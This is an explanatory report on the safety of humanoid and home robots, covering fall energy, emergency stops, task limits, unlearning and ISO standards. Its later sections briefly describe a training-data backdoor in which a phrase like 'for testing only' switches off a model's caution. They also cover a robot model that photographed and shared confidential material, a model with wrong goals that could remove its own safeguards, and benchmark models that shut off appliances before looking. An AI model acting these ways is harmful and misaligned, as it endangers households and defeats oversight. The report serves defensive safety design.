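The people around a robot can change too. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller and co-authors, 2025), from the Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, sketches a five-level scale for the people and machines a robot has to deal with. The lowest level is complete separation, and the highest is contact with children, older people and patients. A family kitchen can go from the bottom of this scale to the top when the grandparents arrive.

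A home robot's manufacturer can't control the room, but it can fix part of the layout by supplying a rail with fixed end stops and a mounting template, and by specifying a minimum aisle width. Installers would then work to set dimensions, much as they do when fitting a dishwasher.

Good figures for the cost of adapting a home to a robot are hard to find. Robot companies tend to present adaptation as an expense that humanoids avoid. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* says Digit can work in buildings made for people "without costly facility modification", but Digit's early customers had to modify their buildings to add the cells. In a home, adding a stair gate or moving the medicine costs little, but widening an aisle by 20 cm could mean replacing the kitchen.

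### When the emergency stop causes the accident

The emergency stop on a conventional robot arm cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, so the same stop can make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

Prather and Keller explain that locking all of a humanoid's joints with brakes doesn't necessarily make it safe, because the locked pose may be unstable and the robot may topple.

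Agility had difficulty stopping Digit safely without making it fall. The robot's third version relied on a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller. The company later built a safety computer into the robot and introduced a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling.

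A category 1 stop needs the battery, the motors and the balancing software to work for a little longer, but one of these may have just failed. Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column shows the main weakness of each response.

| Level | Response | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut all power immediately | The robot collapses |
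| 1 | Apply brakes | It can topple in one piece |
| 2 | Curl up and cover dangerous surfaces | It takes no account of who is nearby |
| 3 | Look around, then move to a safe state | It needs working sensors, software and power |
| 4 | Always move so that a failure can't endanger anyone | It may be unable to work close to people |

Some level 3 robots would also keep enough power in their joints to finish the movement after losing the main supply. Level 4 still depends on sensing, because a robot has to detect where people are to fall away from them, so it isn't purely inherently safer design. If people are standing on both sides, the robot may have no safe direction to fall.

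### The energy of a fall

A falling robot releases energy equal to its mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops:

E = mgh

A 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has gravitational potential energy of 60 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 530 joules, relative to the floor. This is about 265 times the 2 joules of kinetic energy in the lighter kitchen robot's arm at 1 m/s.

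Only part of the 530 joules would go into a person. Bending joints and the floor absorb some of the energy, and some is never released because the robot's centre of mass is still several centimetres above the floor when it is lying down. But someone underneath the robot can't recoil, because they are against the floor. If all 530 joules went into an adult's chest with the stiffness used in ISO/TS 15066, the chest would compress by about 21 cm, which is roughly its full depth. Neither the collision model nor contact limits based on the onset of pain are meaningful at that compression.

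If a robot's proportions and materials stay the same, the energy of a fall is proportional to the fourth power of its height, because mass grows with the cube of height and the centre of mass rises in proportion to height. A robot made 10% taller has a third more mass (1.1³) and a centre of mass 10% higher, so it falls with 46% more energy. A robot half as tall would fall with a sixteenth of the energy.

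Real robots roughly follow this rule. Prather and Keller report that the average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. The other two robots in the table are the padded developer robot Sprout and 1X's NEO. The centre of mass is assumed to be at half height for Sprout and the average humanoid, and at 0.8 m for NEO.

| Robot | Mass | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sprout | 22.7 kg | 120 J |
| NEO | 30 kg | 235 J |
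| Average humanoid | 66 kg | 530 J |

Sprout is about two thirds as tall as the average humanoid and falls with less than a quarter of the energy. Any load a robot drops as it falls also adds energy. Digit 5 can carry 50 pounds (22.7 kg), which would add about 220 joules if dropped from a height of 1 m.

A rigid robot of average height already leaning 5° takes about 1.2 seconds to fall to the floor. An alert adult could often step aside in that time, but a toddler or someone who uses a walking frame probably couldn't.

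### Falls and injuries in 2026

News reports describe falls and injuries, mostly from performances and demonstrations. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. In October, Unitree's new H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a conference in Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree had unveiled the robot, which is intended for security and rescue work, a day earlier.

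Moving limbs caused the injuries in these reports. A Unitree G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach when he leaned in close. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy apparently escaped serious injury. Earlier, in March, another G1 injured a child at a festival in Shanxi when it swung its arm during a dance.

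Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 N. That is less than half the 220 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief blow to the abdomen, yet the boy crouched down in pain. Lim's figure may be too low for a spinning kick. The ISO limit, which is meant for adult workers, may also be much too high for a small child.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". A barrier that kept the crowd out of the robot's reach would have prevented the injury. If the engineers were right, better reliability would not have helped, and neither would an instruction filter, since nobody asked the robot to kick a child.

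These reports can't show how often robots fall on people. Journalists and bystanders are more likely to share a spectacular failure than a quiet collapse in a warehouse, and nobody publishes how many hours humanoids spend near the public in total. Digit had logged more than 65,000 hours by September, but it worked behind barriers, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence about falls in a shared room.

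### Wheels instead of legs

The most direct way to remove the hazard of a robot falling during an emergency stop is to build one that stays upright without power. Its centre of mass has to remain above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. Three or four wheels on a wide base can achieve this, but a robot on two side-by-side wheels has to balance as a legged one does.

Lighter arms reduce the danger of a fall as well as the force of a blow, because heavy arms can tip a robot even on a stable base. Suppose the two kitchen robots have the same 28 kg body on a base 50 cm across. With both arms stretched forward and a full load, the centre of mass of the robot with lighter arms moves 14 cm from the middle of the base, well inside the 25 cm limit. With the heavier arms it moves 30 cm, and the robot tips over. To prevent this, the designer would have to add weight low down,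 widen the base or stop both arms from stretching out together.

Braking also reduces this margin. If the lighter robot stops from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, the effect is like moving its centre of mass another 14 cm forward, assuming the centre of mass is 40 cm above the floor. With both arms out, that is just enough to lift the back wheels.

Helping someone stand is the hardest test of the robot's stability. If a person puts 140 N on the gripper when the arm is at full reach, the 40 kg robot tips over. With the arm extended only 0.5 m from the centre of the base, the robot has more than twice the resistance to tipping that it needs. A mechanical stop could keep the arm within that range, but the robot would have to get closer to the person, leaving less room for their feet.

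A legged robot can climb stairs, step over a toy, cross rough ground and take a quick step to recover from a push. It also takes up less floor space than a robot with a wide base, which leaves more room in a narrow kitchen. A robot on small wheels has trouble climbing a step of more than a few centimetres, so a family in a two-storey house would have to buy a second robot, carry the first one up and down, or do the upstairs chores themselves.

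Stairs are also dangerous for wheeled robots. If the 40 kg kitchen robot rolls off the top of a flight 2.7 m high, it releases almost 1,060 joules, twice as much as the average humanoid does when it falls over. A raised strip or a gate at the top is a cheap way to prevent this.

For cooking, washing up and laundry on one floor, wheels work almost as well as legs. Warehouses and factories mostly have flat floors too. Claims Journal describes humanoids with legs as less predictable than similar machines on wheels and a bigger safety risk near people. The case for legs is strongest on building sites, in disaster areas and in homes with stairs, where wheels can't do the job.

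### Smaller bodies, sitting down and clear zones

If a robot needs legs, its designer can still make its falls less harmful. The most dependable way is to make the body lower and lighter, which helps whatever causes the fall but reduces reach and strength. Sprout, which is 1.07 m tall, can't put plates on a high shelf. A body that extends upwards only when necessary would recover some of the reach and let the robot keep its weight close to the ground while moving around.

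Prather and Keller also mention soft contact points, air bags and overhead gantries. A gantry holds the robot from above, which nearly eliminates falls, but the robot can go only where the gantry goes. An air bag has to detect the fall and inflate in time.

According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), Digit 5 watches for people and can avoid them, stop or lower itself into a seated position. A company video shows it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If sitting or kneeling lowers a robot's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 m, it halves the energy of a fall, and a robot resting firmly on the floor is unlikely to topple.

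A robot needs time and power to kneel, and if it kneels suddenly, it could trap a foot or spill what it is carrying. Prather and Keller warn that movements meant to restore balance can add new hazards. Passive damping would be a useful backup. An electric motor with its windings short-circuited resists turning even without outside power, so a designer could use this effect to make the knees fold slowly after a power failure. The robot might still tip sideways, but more slowly.

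The remaining option is to keep people out of range. Prather and Keller give the example of a clear zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, which would extend further in the direction of travel. If someone enters the zone, the robot stops stepping and stands almost still. They say they aren't recommending this size as a standard.

For the average humanoid, the zone covers 8.3 m², more than the whole 7.2 m² kitchen. Sprout's would cover 3.6 m², half the kitchen. A full-size humanoid that followed this rule would therefore stop walking whenever anyone came in. A warehouse has more room. If none overlapped, 150 of the 8.3 m² zones would take up about 1,250 m², less than half the area of Diez's cells, and the zones move with the robots.

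### A safety standard for robots that balance

The IEEE group identified stability as the most significant technical and safety barrier to using humanoids around people. Its report found no published test method designed for humanoids and no agreed definition of stability. It proposes tests in which a robot is pushed while standing, walks over uneven ground, carries loads, hands objects to people and recovers from a fall.

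Prather and Keller also question whether dangerous failures per hour, the usual measure of reliability for protective functions in machine safety standards, is enough. It suits a relay or a brake, but a humanoid can slip on a wet floor while every component is working. The group thinks success rates for whole behaviours would be more informative. For example, a robot that stumbles once a day and recovers 99.9% of the time falls about once every three years. If 10,000 homes each had one, there would be about ten falls a day in total.

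Existing safety standards leave a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, according to BSI, Britain's national standards body. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around, while ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial settings. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also concluded that safety standards lag behind the technology.

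ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the industrial part of this gap. It will set safety requirements for mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs, wheels or something else. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when committee members comment on the text. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

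The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not apply to humanoids in shopping centres, amusement parks or home kitchens. ISO points to ISO 13482 for robots in non-industrial settings, but Prather and Keller note that this standard only instructs manufacturers to minimise instability and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. Unlike a humanoid that needs power to balance, a wheelchair stays upright when it is switched off.

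## Limiting the tasks a robot may do

A robot's task scope is the set of tasks, objects, places and people it is permitted or able to deal with. Permission and ability can differ widely. For example, a kitchen robot with strong fingers can hold a knife even if a rule forbids it, so the protection depends on what enforces the rule.

A designer can write the scope as four lists. For the lighter kitchen robot, they might look like this.

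| List | Allowed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Fetch, carry, put down, open, press, wipe, steady a person | Cut, lift a person |
| Objects | Up to 1 kg and below 45 °C | Knives, hot pans, bleach |
| Places | Kitchen and living room | Stairs, nursery |
| People | Adults in the household | Children within reach of a moving arm |

The lists of actions and objects have to be used together, because most hazards come from a combination of the two. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of household safety reasoning, links each cause of a hazard to a robot action and to the object properties that make the action dangerous. Suppose a robot has seven actions, including microwaving, and 30 objects, ten of them metal, which makes 210 combinations. Banning metal objects removes 70 of them, and banning the microwave removes 30. Banning only metal in the microwave removes ten, but then the robot has to recognise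 metal.

The list of people is the hardest to apply. Roberta Nelson Shea, who oversees technical compliance at the robot arm maker Universal Robots, told Raconteur that no safety device is yet designed to detect children reliably.

### Five ways to enforce a scope

The weakest method is to write the limits in the manual. SwitchBot's *Safety Information* tells owners to supervise children and pets while the robot is running. One robot vacuum's manual, *Important Safety Instructions*, restricts the machine to indoor household use, away from lit candles and fragile objects. SoftBank Robotics' *Handling the machine* prohibits using the company's cleaning robot in any way the manual doesn't describe.

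Limits written in a manual work only if the user reads and follows them. A visitor won't have seen the manual, and a toddler can't read it. Manufacturers also struggle to foresee what people will try. Nelson Shea gives the example of a label on American lawnmowers that warns users not to hold them up to trim hedges.

The robot's AI model can refuse hazardous instructions even if no one has read the manual, but its refusals are unreliable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that household agents in a 2024 test refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. The best 2026 models tested by Chang and colleagues refused about 72%.

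A fixed library of approved skills is a stronger limit. The AI model can only choose skills from the library, and a separate program rejects everything else. If "cut" isn't in the library, rewording the request won't add it. Engineers can test this program thoroughly because it only checks whether a skill's name is on a list.

Checking a skill's name doesn't rule out harm, because the skill can do more than its name suggests. "Move an object from A to B" covers moving a knife to where someone is sitting. The method also doesn't fit every robot, because a vision-language-action model may never produce a skill name to check.

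A developer can instead leave a skill, such as cutting, out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and no separate program has to block it. But models generalise, and the movements for spreading butter are not very different from those for slicing. In tests by Chang and colleagues, even harmless demonstrations made π0.5 more dangerous, because closing a door takes the same skill whether or not a cat is in the way.

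Developers may not know what they have left out of a robot's training data. OpenVLA, a model that other developers can download and adapt, learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. Anyone who builds on it and wants a robot that can't cut would have to search all of those demonstrations for cutting and anything similar.

The strongest way to limit a robot's tasks is to give it a body that can't perform the excluded ones. A gripper that can't squeeze harder than 60 N won't open a very stiff jar, whatever its software does. This method fails when an excluded task requires no more physical capability than the permitted ones. For example, a gripper that can hold a wooden spoon can also hold a carving knife.

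### NEO and hot, heavy or sharp things

Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, said in 2025 that the company's home humanoid, NEO, can't pick up anything too heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Owners can also keep NEO out of parts of their home.

NEO seems physically able to use a knife, so its limit on handling sharp things is probably in the software or the training. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives a payload of 18 pounds (about 8 kg) per arm, and a kitchen knife weighs a few hundred grams at most. 1X's *NEO's Hands* advertises hands suited to tool use that can position objects to within 0.2 mm. A newsletter, Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*, attributes the limit to multiple layers of safety systems but doesn't explain how they work. An interview remark and a newsletter are weak evidence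 for a limit that a family would rely on.

Remote control can also bypass limits on what a robot has learned to do. If NEO doesn't know a chore, its owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely, or control it themselves with a virtual reality headset. In the Wall Street Journal's 2025 demonstration, NEO did nothing autonomously. A model that never learned to use a knife offers no protection when a person is moving the hands. A temperature sensor in the palm that stops the fingers from closing on a hot pan could work whether the model or a person is controlling the robot, if the remote operator can't override it.

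### Removing a skill after training

A company might decide only after training that its robot shouldn't have a particular skill. Training a new model without demonstrations of that skill is the most dependable solution, but it can be expensive. Researchers have therefore tried "unlearning", which changes a trained model to remove one behaviour and keep the rest.

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) compared five unlearning methods on OpenVLA. The crudest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at the unwanted examples. After gradient ascent, unsafe or disallowed behaviour appeared in 5% of tests, but the model completed only 40% of its tasks. The paper's own method changes selected parts of the model and also trains it on the behaviours it should keep. It had the same 5% violation rate, and the model completed 78% of its tasks.

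Even with this method, the model's accuracy on actions it was supposed to keep fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for gradient ascent.

The unwanted behaviour also partly returned when Ranjan and Polyzou compressed the model by storing each number in four bits, a common way to fit a large model onto a small computer. Violations rose from 5% to 8% with their method and from 5% to 16% with gradient ascent, though one of the other three methods had slightly fewer violations after compression. A robot maker that tests only the full model and ships a compressed one could miss such an increase. Ranjan and Polyzou don't guarantee that the behaviour is gone, and they leave open whether their method removes the underlying knowledge or only suppresses it.

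A test on a real robot arm gives more reason for doubt. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup. Thirty of these taught it to let go in the wrong place, so that the cup toppled. One edit steered the model towards the correct movements, and the robot then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. A model retrained without the 30 bad demonstrations succeeded in all 20.

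The edited model behaved almost as well, but it still carried traces of the removed data. Li and colleagues used a statistical test designed to identify which demonstrations a model was trained on. The test picked out the 30 removed demonstrations perfectly, as it had before the edit. For retrained models, its score was much closer to chance. None of the edited models they audited matched a retrained one in both behaviour and traces of the old data. The traces don't prove that the bad habit would return, which Li and colleagues didn't test, but they make it unwise to treat 18 good trials as proof of removal.

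Unlearning has worked better for correcting mistakes. Robots sometimes close the gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they were holding the object. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity inside the models that were strong during this mistake and weak during successful runs, then retrained the models to suppress them. The frequency of the mistake fell by 21.7 percentage points on average, and task success rose by 22.1 points. However, the models lost 11% of the behaviours that had worked before.

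Unlike removing a mistake, which helps the robot do its job, removing its ability to cut takes away a useful skill. Cutting also shares most of its movements with wiping and spreading, so an edit that removes cutting may well damage those skills too.

A robot that learns from its owners may also learn habits that need to be removed. If a teenager teaches the family robot to throw things, for example, the parents will want to undo it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this in simulation, with several users correcting one robot in turn. After one user was removed, the habit that user had taught shrank to 15% of its original strength when the remaining users all opposed it and kept training the robot. It stayed there because the robot was still training on the removed user's stored corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced the habit to 2%.

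A removed user's influence is easier to erase if people correct the robot by taking over the controls completely. The manufacturer can then repeat the other users' training sessions in their original order and get almost exactly the robot that would have existed without the removed user. If people only nudge the robot, each recorded correction is partly the robot's own movement, which the removed user had already influenced. None of the methods Pathak and Krishna tested could fully undo that influence.

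Developers should prefer leaving a dangerous skill out of the training data to removing it from the trained model, and should retest the exact version of the model that runs on the robot.

### The six kitchen tasks under these limits

Under the four lists at the start of this section, the kitchen robot may do two of its six tasks unsupervised, two more with supervision, and the other two not at all. The points show how two imaginary owners might divide 100 among the tasks by how much they want help with each.

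| Task | Under the limits | Busy parent | Older person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a dishwasher | Kept, except for sharp knives | 40 | 15 |
| Carrying a pan of hot water | Dropped | 10 | 15 |
| Chopping vegetables | Dropped | 35 | 10 |
| Opening a jar | Kept, except for stiff lids | 10 | 10 |
| Fetching medicine | Only if someone checks the label | 5 | 20 |
| Helping a person stand | Only with a helper beside them | 0 | 30 |

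Both owners lose a third of the tasks, but when tasks are weighted by importance, the parent loses 45 points and the older person loses 25. If the older person lives alone, the robot can't help them stand because there is no helper, and the loss rises to 55. If they also can't read the label on a medicine bottle, it rises to 75. Requiring someone to be present reduces the robot's usefulness least in a busy household and most for a person who bought it because nobody else is there.

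The parent's robot has to stop whenever a child comes within reach, so in a family kitchen it could be stopped for most of the evening.

The limits on the two dropped tasks must be enforced in different ways. For hot pans, a temperature sensor in the gripper could stop the fingers from closing. For knives, the owner can keep them in a drawer that the robot can't open, and the manufacturer can leave cutting out of the skill library. With enclosed choppers and pasta baskets, the robot could still do part of both tasks.

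Supervision needs enforcing too. The robot could help someone stand only while a helper holds down a button, so that it stops if the helper lets go or walks away. A message that reads "Is a helper present?" is a much weaker safeguard, because people will soon tap "yes" without reading it.

### Intended use in ISO 13482

ISO 13482, the safety standard for robots outside industry, covers hazards under intended or reasonably foreseeable use, as Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*. In machinery safety, intended use is use that follows the manufacturer's instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer didn't intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour.

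Under the second idea, a manufacturer can't rely on the manual alone. If a robot takes spoken instructions and has hands, somebody will ask it to slice bread. Excluding slicing in the manual doesn't make that request less predictable, so the manufacturer still has to deal with the risk.

ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) covers service robots in homes and businesses and is meant to replace the first edition, from 2014. National standards bodies voted on the draft in autumn 2024. DPS, Albania's standards body, dates the registration of the final draft to 24 July 2025. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it as being in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained current.

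The 2024 draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them falls within its scope, so a manufacturer can't exempt a home robot by adding a factory job. One clause covers autonomous decisions and follows the three steps of ISO 12100. Another covers limits on where a robot may operate, which corresponds to the list of places. The draft also warns designers to consider whether the measurements in some older standards apply to elderly people and children.

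The draft standard has no requirements for transporting people, so if a software update let the kitchen robot carry someone upstairs, the standard would not cover that task.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the revision has no binding criteria or test methods for the hazards created when people and robots change each other's behaviour. The 2024 draft does include a section on verifying autonomous decisions and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. But no test of the robot alone can reveal, for example, that an older person has started leaning on it when they walk.

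### One general robot or several narrow ones?

One argument for limiting a robot's tasks is that standards and safety assessments can then focus on its particular hazards. ISO's draft excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards, which can cover one kind of machine in detail. In explaining why ISO 13482 needs revising, BSI notes that the market has split into types of robot with different hazards. An engineer assessing a laundry-folding robot can ignore knives and boiling water.

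Lee argues against restricting a home robot to narrow conditions. He says that a robot that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid, and that making homes more like factories would make the robot less useful. 1X promotes NEO's generality. In IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores*, Børnich described the robot's tasks as "not predetermined", because owners tell it to do the chores they dislike.

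A robot's narrow scope may also be temporary. According to The Robot Report, 1X expects NEO to gain abilities with every software update, and owners can train it for new tasks. An assessment of the robot on the day of sale would then cover less and less of what it does. In *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call for mandatory testing and certification of AI systems that act in the physical world. For a home robot, the testing and certification would have to cover updates.

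Skills that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the kitchen robot is allowed to fill a mug from the cold tap, put it in the microwave, press start and bring the mug to its owner. It has no skill called "carry hot liquid", and it checks that the mug is cool when it first picks it up, but it can still end up carrying hot water because the microwave heats the mug after that check.

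Two minutes in a microwave at 800 W delivers 96,000 joules. Heating 300 ml of water by 1 °C takes about 1,260 joules, so if nearly all the energy goes into the water, it warms from 20 to about 96 °C. The robot then carries a mug of almost boiling water across the kitchen, although every step was on the approved list and the mug was within the limit when the robot checked it before heating.

Checking the temperature again at every grasp would solve this, as would leaving the mug in the microwave for the owner to collect. But a designer has to think of the sequence first, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly as skills are added. A robot with five skills has 625 possible four-step sequences (5⁴). With 20 skills it has 160,000, and adding a twenty-first in an update creates more than 34,000 new ones. Most are pointless or harmless, but someone has to find the few dangerous ones.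 Simulations may not help with the mug sequence, since objects in the simulator that Chang and colleagues used have no temperature or contents.

This arithmetic favours narrow robots, but a robot with few skills isn't necessarily safe. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The cord pulls the pitcher off the table, though the arm never touches it. A robot that could only move lamps could do the same.

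Stopping a robot when it reaches the limit of its scope can also cause problems. If a robot carrying a drink receives a new instruction or reaches a room it may not enter, it can't simply abandon the task. Tsai and colleagues argue that it must secure the load first. A scope therefore has to include a safe way to stop each permitted task, such as putting the load down on a surface that is always available.

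Some companies give a narrow job to a robot that runs a general model. According to Popa, the order-packing robot R-noid runs AI from Physical Intelligence, which developed the general-purpose model π0.5. The employer controls the room and the tasks, so the robot can do a narrow job even though its model could learn others.

A household can make a similar division by leaving the most hazardous steps to appliances. A general-purpose robot could load and start a food processor or a microwave without holding a knife or standing over a pan. The owner would still have to take out the hot food or wait for it to cool.

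## Harm that remains, and limits that software can change

A robot that stays within every limit on force, speed and mass can still cause a serious injury by releasing energy already in the home.

### A push at the top of the stairs

Suppose a 70 kg person stands at the top of a staircase with their back to it, and the kitchen robot rolls forward with one arm out and presses on their chest. If the person's centre of mass is 10 cm in front of their heels, a steady push of about 53 N at a height of 1.3 m tips them over backwards (70 × 9.81 × 0.1 ÷ 1.3). That is well below the 140 N contact limit for sustained force on the chest.

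The person can't recover by stepping back, as they would on a flat floor, because there is no floor behind them. Pushing them past their point of balance takes 3 or 4 joules. If a 70 kg person then falls 2.5 m, gravity releases 70 × 9.81 × 2.5, or about 1,700 joules, roughly 500 times the energy of the robot's push. Their body would probably absorb this energy in several impacts on the way down, any of which could break a hip or a skull.

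Lighter arms, padding and a speed cap barely help, because a slow, soft push works just as well.

### Gas, hot oil, pills and a locked door

Turning on a gas burner takes less than a joule. If the flame doesn't light, a 3 kW burner lets out roughly 0.28 m³ of gas an hour. After three hours, the air in a sealed kitchen of 2.4 by 3 m with a 2.4 m ceiling would be 5% gas, which is about the lowest concentration that can explode. Burning that gas would release more than 30 million joules.

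A robot can cause harm while using very little force. It can set a pan of oil gently on the stove, then go to answer the door and leave the oil to catch fire. It can give someone the wrong medicine, which does its damage chemically, however little force it takes to lift the pill. It can lock a bedroom door at night and trap the person inside if the house catches fire.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research laboratory for the safety of AI in the physical world, slightly overstate the case when they argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also covers fire, explosion and dangerous gases, but only from the machine itself or from substances it produces or uses. The hazards from the family's oil and pills fit awkwardly within that scope, and the hazard from their stairs falls outside it.

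Changes to the house can deal with a good part of these hazards.

| Hazard | Change to the house | What the robot still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fall down the stairs | Keep a wheeled robot downstairs, where it can't reach the top step | Nothing, unless someone carries it up |
| Unlit gas | A hob that shuts off the gas when there is no flame, or an electric hob | Whether a towel is too close to the burner |
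| Burning oil | A hob that switches off when a pan overheats | Whether smoke comes from a fire or from frying |
| Wrong medicine | A locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time | Whether the right person is taking it |
| Locked door | A lock that opens from the inside without a key | Whether someone outside needs to get in |

These changes work whether a robot or a person makes the mistake. A hob that shuts off unlit gas also protects the family from their own mistakes, so it may be worth buying even without a robot. The changes don't suit every home, though. A family caring for someone with dementia may need a door that person can't open at night, and then somebody has to be ready to open it in a fire.

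### When doing nothing is harmful

A limit on force or speed can only stop a robot from doing something. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house in which doing nothing can be dangerous. In one task, a smoke alarm sounds because a pan of oil is overheating. Unless someone switches off the stove within 170 seconds, the oil ignites and keeps burning even with the burner off. An emergency stop would make the robot's arm safe but leave the oil heating.

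Linking the robot's emergency stop to the hob would solve this case. The Machinery Regulation already has a similar rule for machines designed to work together, whose stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if leaving it on could be dangerous. The link would give anyone who hacked the robot a route to the hob, so it should only be able to switch the hob off.

The same alarm sounds in three other HomeLoop tasks, but the pan is already on fire, the resident is cooking normally or the sensor is faulty. ElMallah and colleagues tested six AI models that could check household sensors and cameras, control appliances and send a robot to look. The best, Astra, fully succeeded on 12 of 20 tasks in each of two runs.

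The models intervened too readily. Failed runs with a wrongful intervention outnumbered those with a missed intervention by more than two to one. Astra and two other models switched off the stove or the water main before looking at any images, even when nothing was wrong.

It may be better for a robot to react to a false alarm than to miss a real fire. Switching off the stove by mistake spoils dinner, while missing a fire can destroy the house, so many families would accept several spoiled dinners to avoid one fire. But if the robot calls the fire brigade every time someone fries bacon, the family will soon switch it off.

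A fixed rule also works poorly here. Closing the water main whenever a leak sensor gets wet is the right response to a burst hose, which releases 40 litres a minute in the simulation, but not to a drink spilled beside the sensor. The sensor reading is the same in both cases, so the robot has to look at the floor to tell them apart.

### Four ways to hold a limit in place

A limit is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. To cap grip force at 60 N, for example, the manufacturer can fit a motor and gears that can't exceed that force. It can fit a stronger motor and add a separate safety controller, a small computer that monitors the force and cuts the power above 60 N. It can store the 60 N limit as a setting in the firmware, the ordinary software that runs the motor. Or it can train the AI model to grip gently and rely on that training.

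| What enforces the cap | After a component fault | After a faulty update | Against an intruder | If the model pursues the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | Still holds | Still holds | Holds unless someone changes the parts | Holds, but the robot could use a lever |
| Separate safety controller | Usually detects the fault and stops the arm | Holds unless the update changes the controller | Holds unless the intruder also breaks into the controller | Holds, but only for what the controller measures |
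| Ordinary firmware | May fail without warning | Can fail in every robot at once | Fails if the intruder can change the setting | Holds only if the model can't change the software |
| Learned habit | Unpredictable | Retraining can weaken it | Fails if someone tricks or retrains the model | Gives no protection |

A model pursues the wrong goal if training has left it with aims its owner doesn't share. It may still be good at gripping gently, but it has no reason to do so when a hard grip serves its aims better.

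A weak motor is the strongest of the four limits, but it restricts only the force at the gripper. A robot that pushes on the long arm of a lever with 60 N can produce 600 N at the other end if the long arm is ten times the length of the short one. Alt and colleagues add that a robot with access to its own body might remove its safeguards. They present this as an intuition about advanced robots, so it is a weaker reason for concern than the ordinary faults in the table. Screws that the robot can't reach and a switch that cuts the power when the casing opens would make the safeguards harder to remove, although a second robot could still reach the screws.

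Safety habits that models learn as chatbots have already failed to carry over to robots. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude controlled a robot. Claude refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, but when someone asked, it photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and shared the picture. Sinha and colleagues describe another way learned habits could fail. An attacker could plant examples in the training data so that a harmless-looking phrase such as "for testing only" switches off the model's caution.

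Safety also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on a remote server, its developer can guard it, but an intruder may get into the connection to the robot. If it runs on the robot, it keeps working when the internet fails, but anyone who owns the robot also has the model. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects this access to make it easier to hack the model or train away its guardrails.

### What a safety rating measures

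A safety-rated controller is one whose maker has shown that it rarely fails to act when needed. The usual standard for machines is ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery*. Most of its examples are stationary factory machines, but the current edition (2023) also covers small kitchen machines.

The standard rates a whole safety function, from the sensor that detects a problem to the switch that cuts the power. A "dangerous failure" leaves the function unable to do its job. The robot may keep working normally, so nobody notices the failure until the function is needed, such as when someone's hand is in the gripper. The five performance levels, a to e, correspond to different rates of dangerous failure. The rates below come from *Machine Safety*, a set of university course notes (Lundteigen, 2026).

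| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
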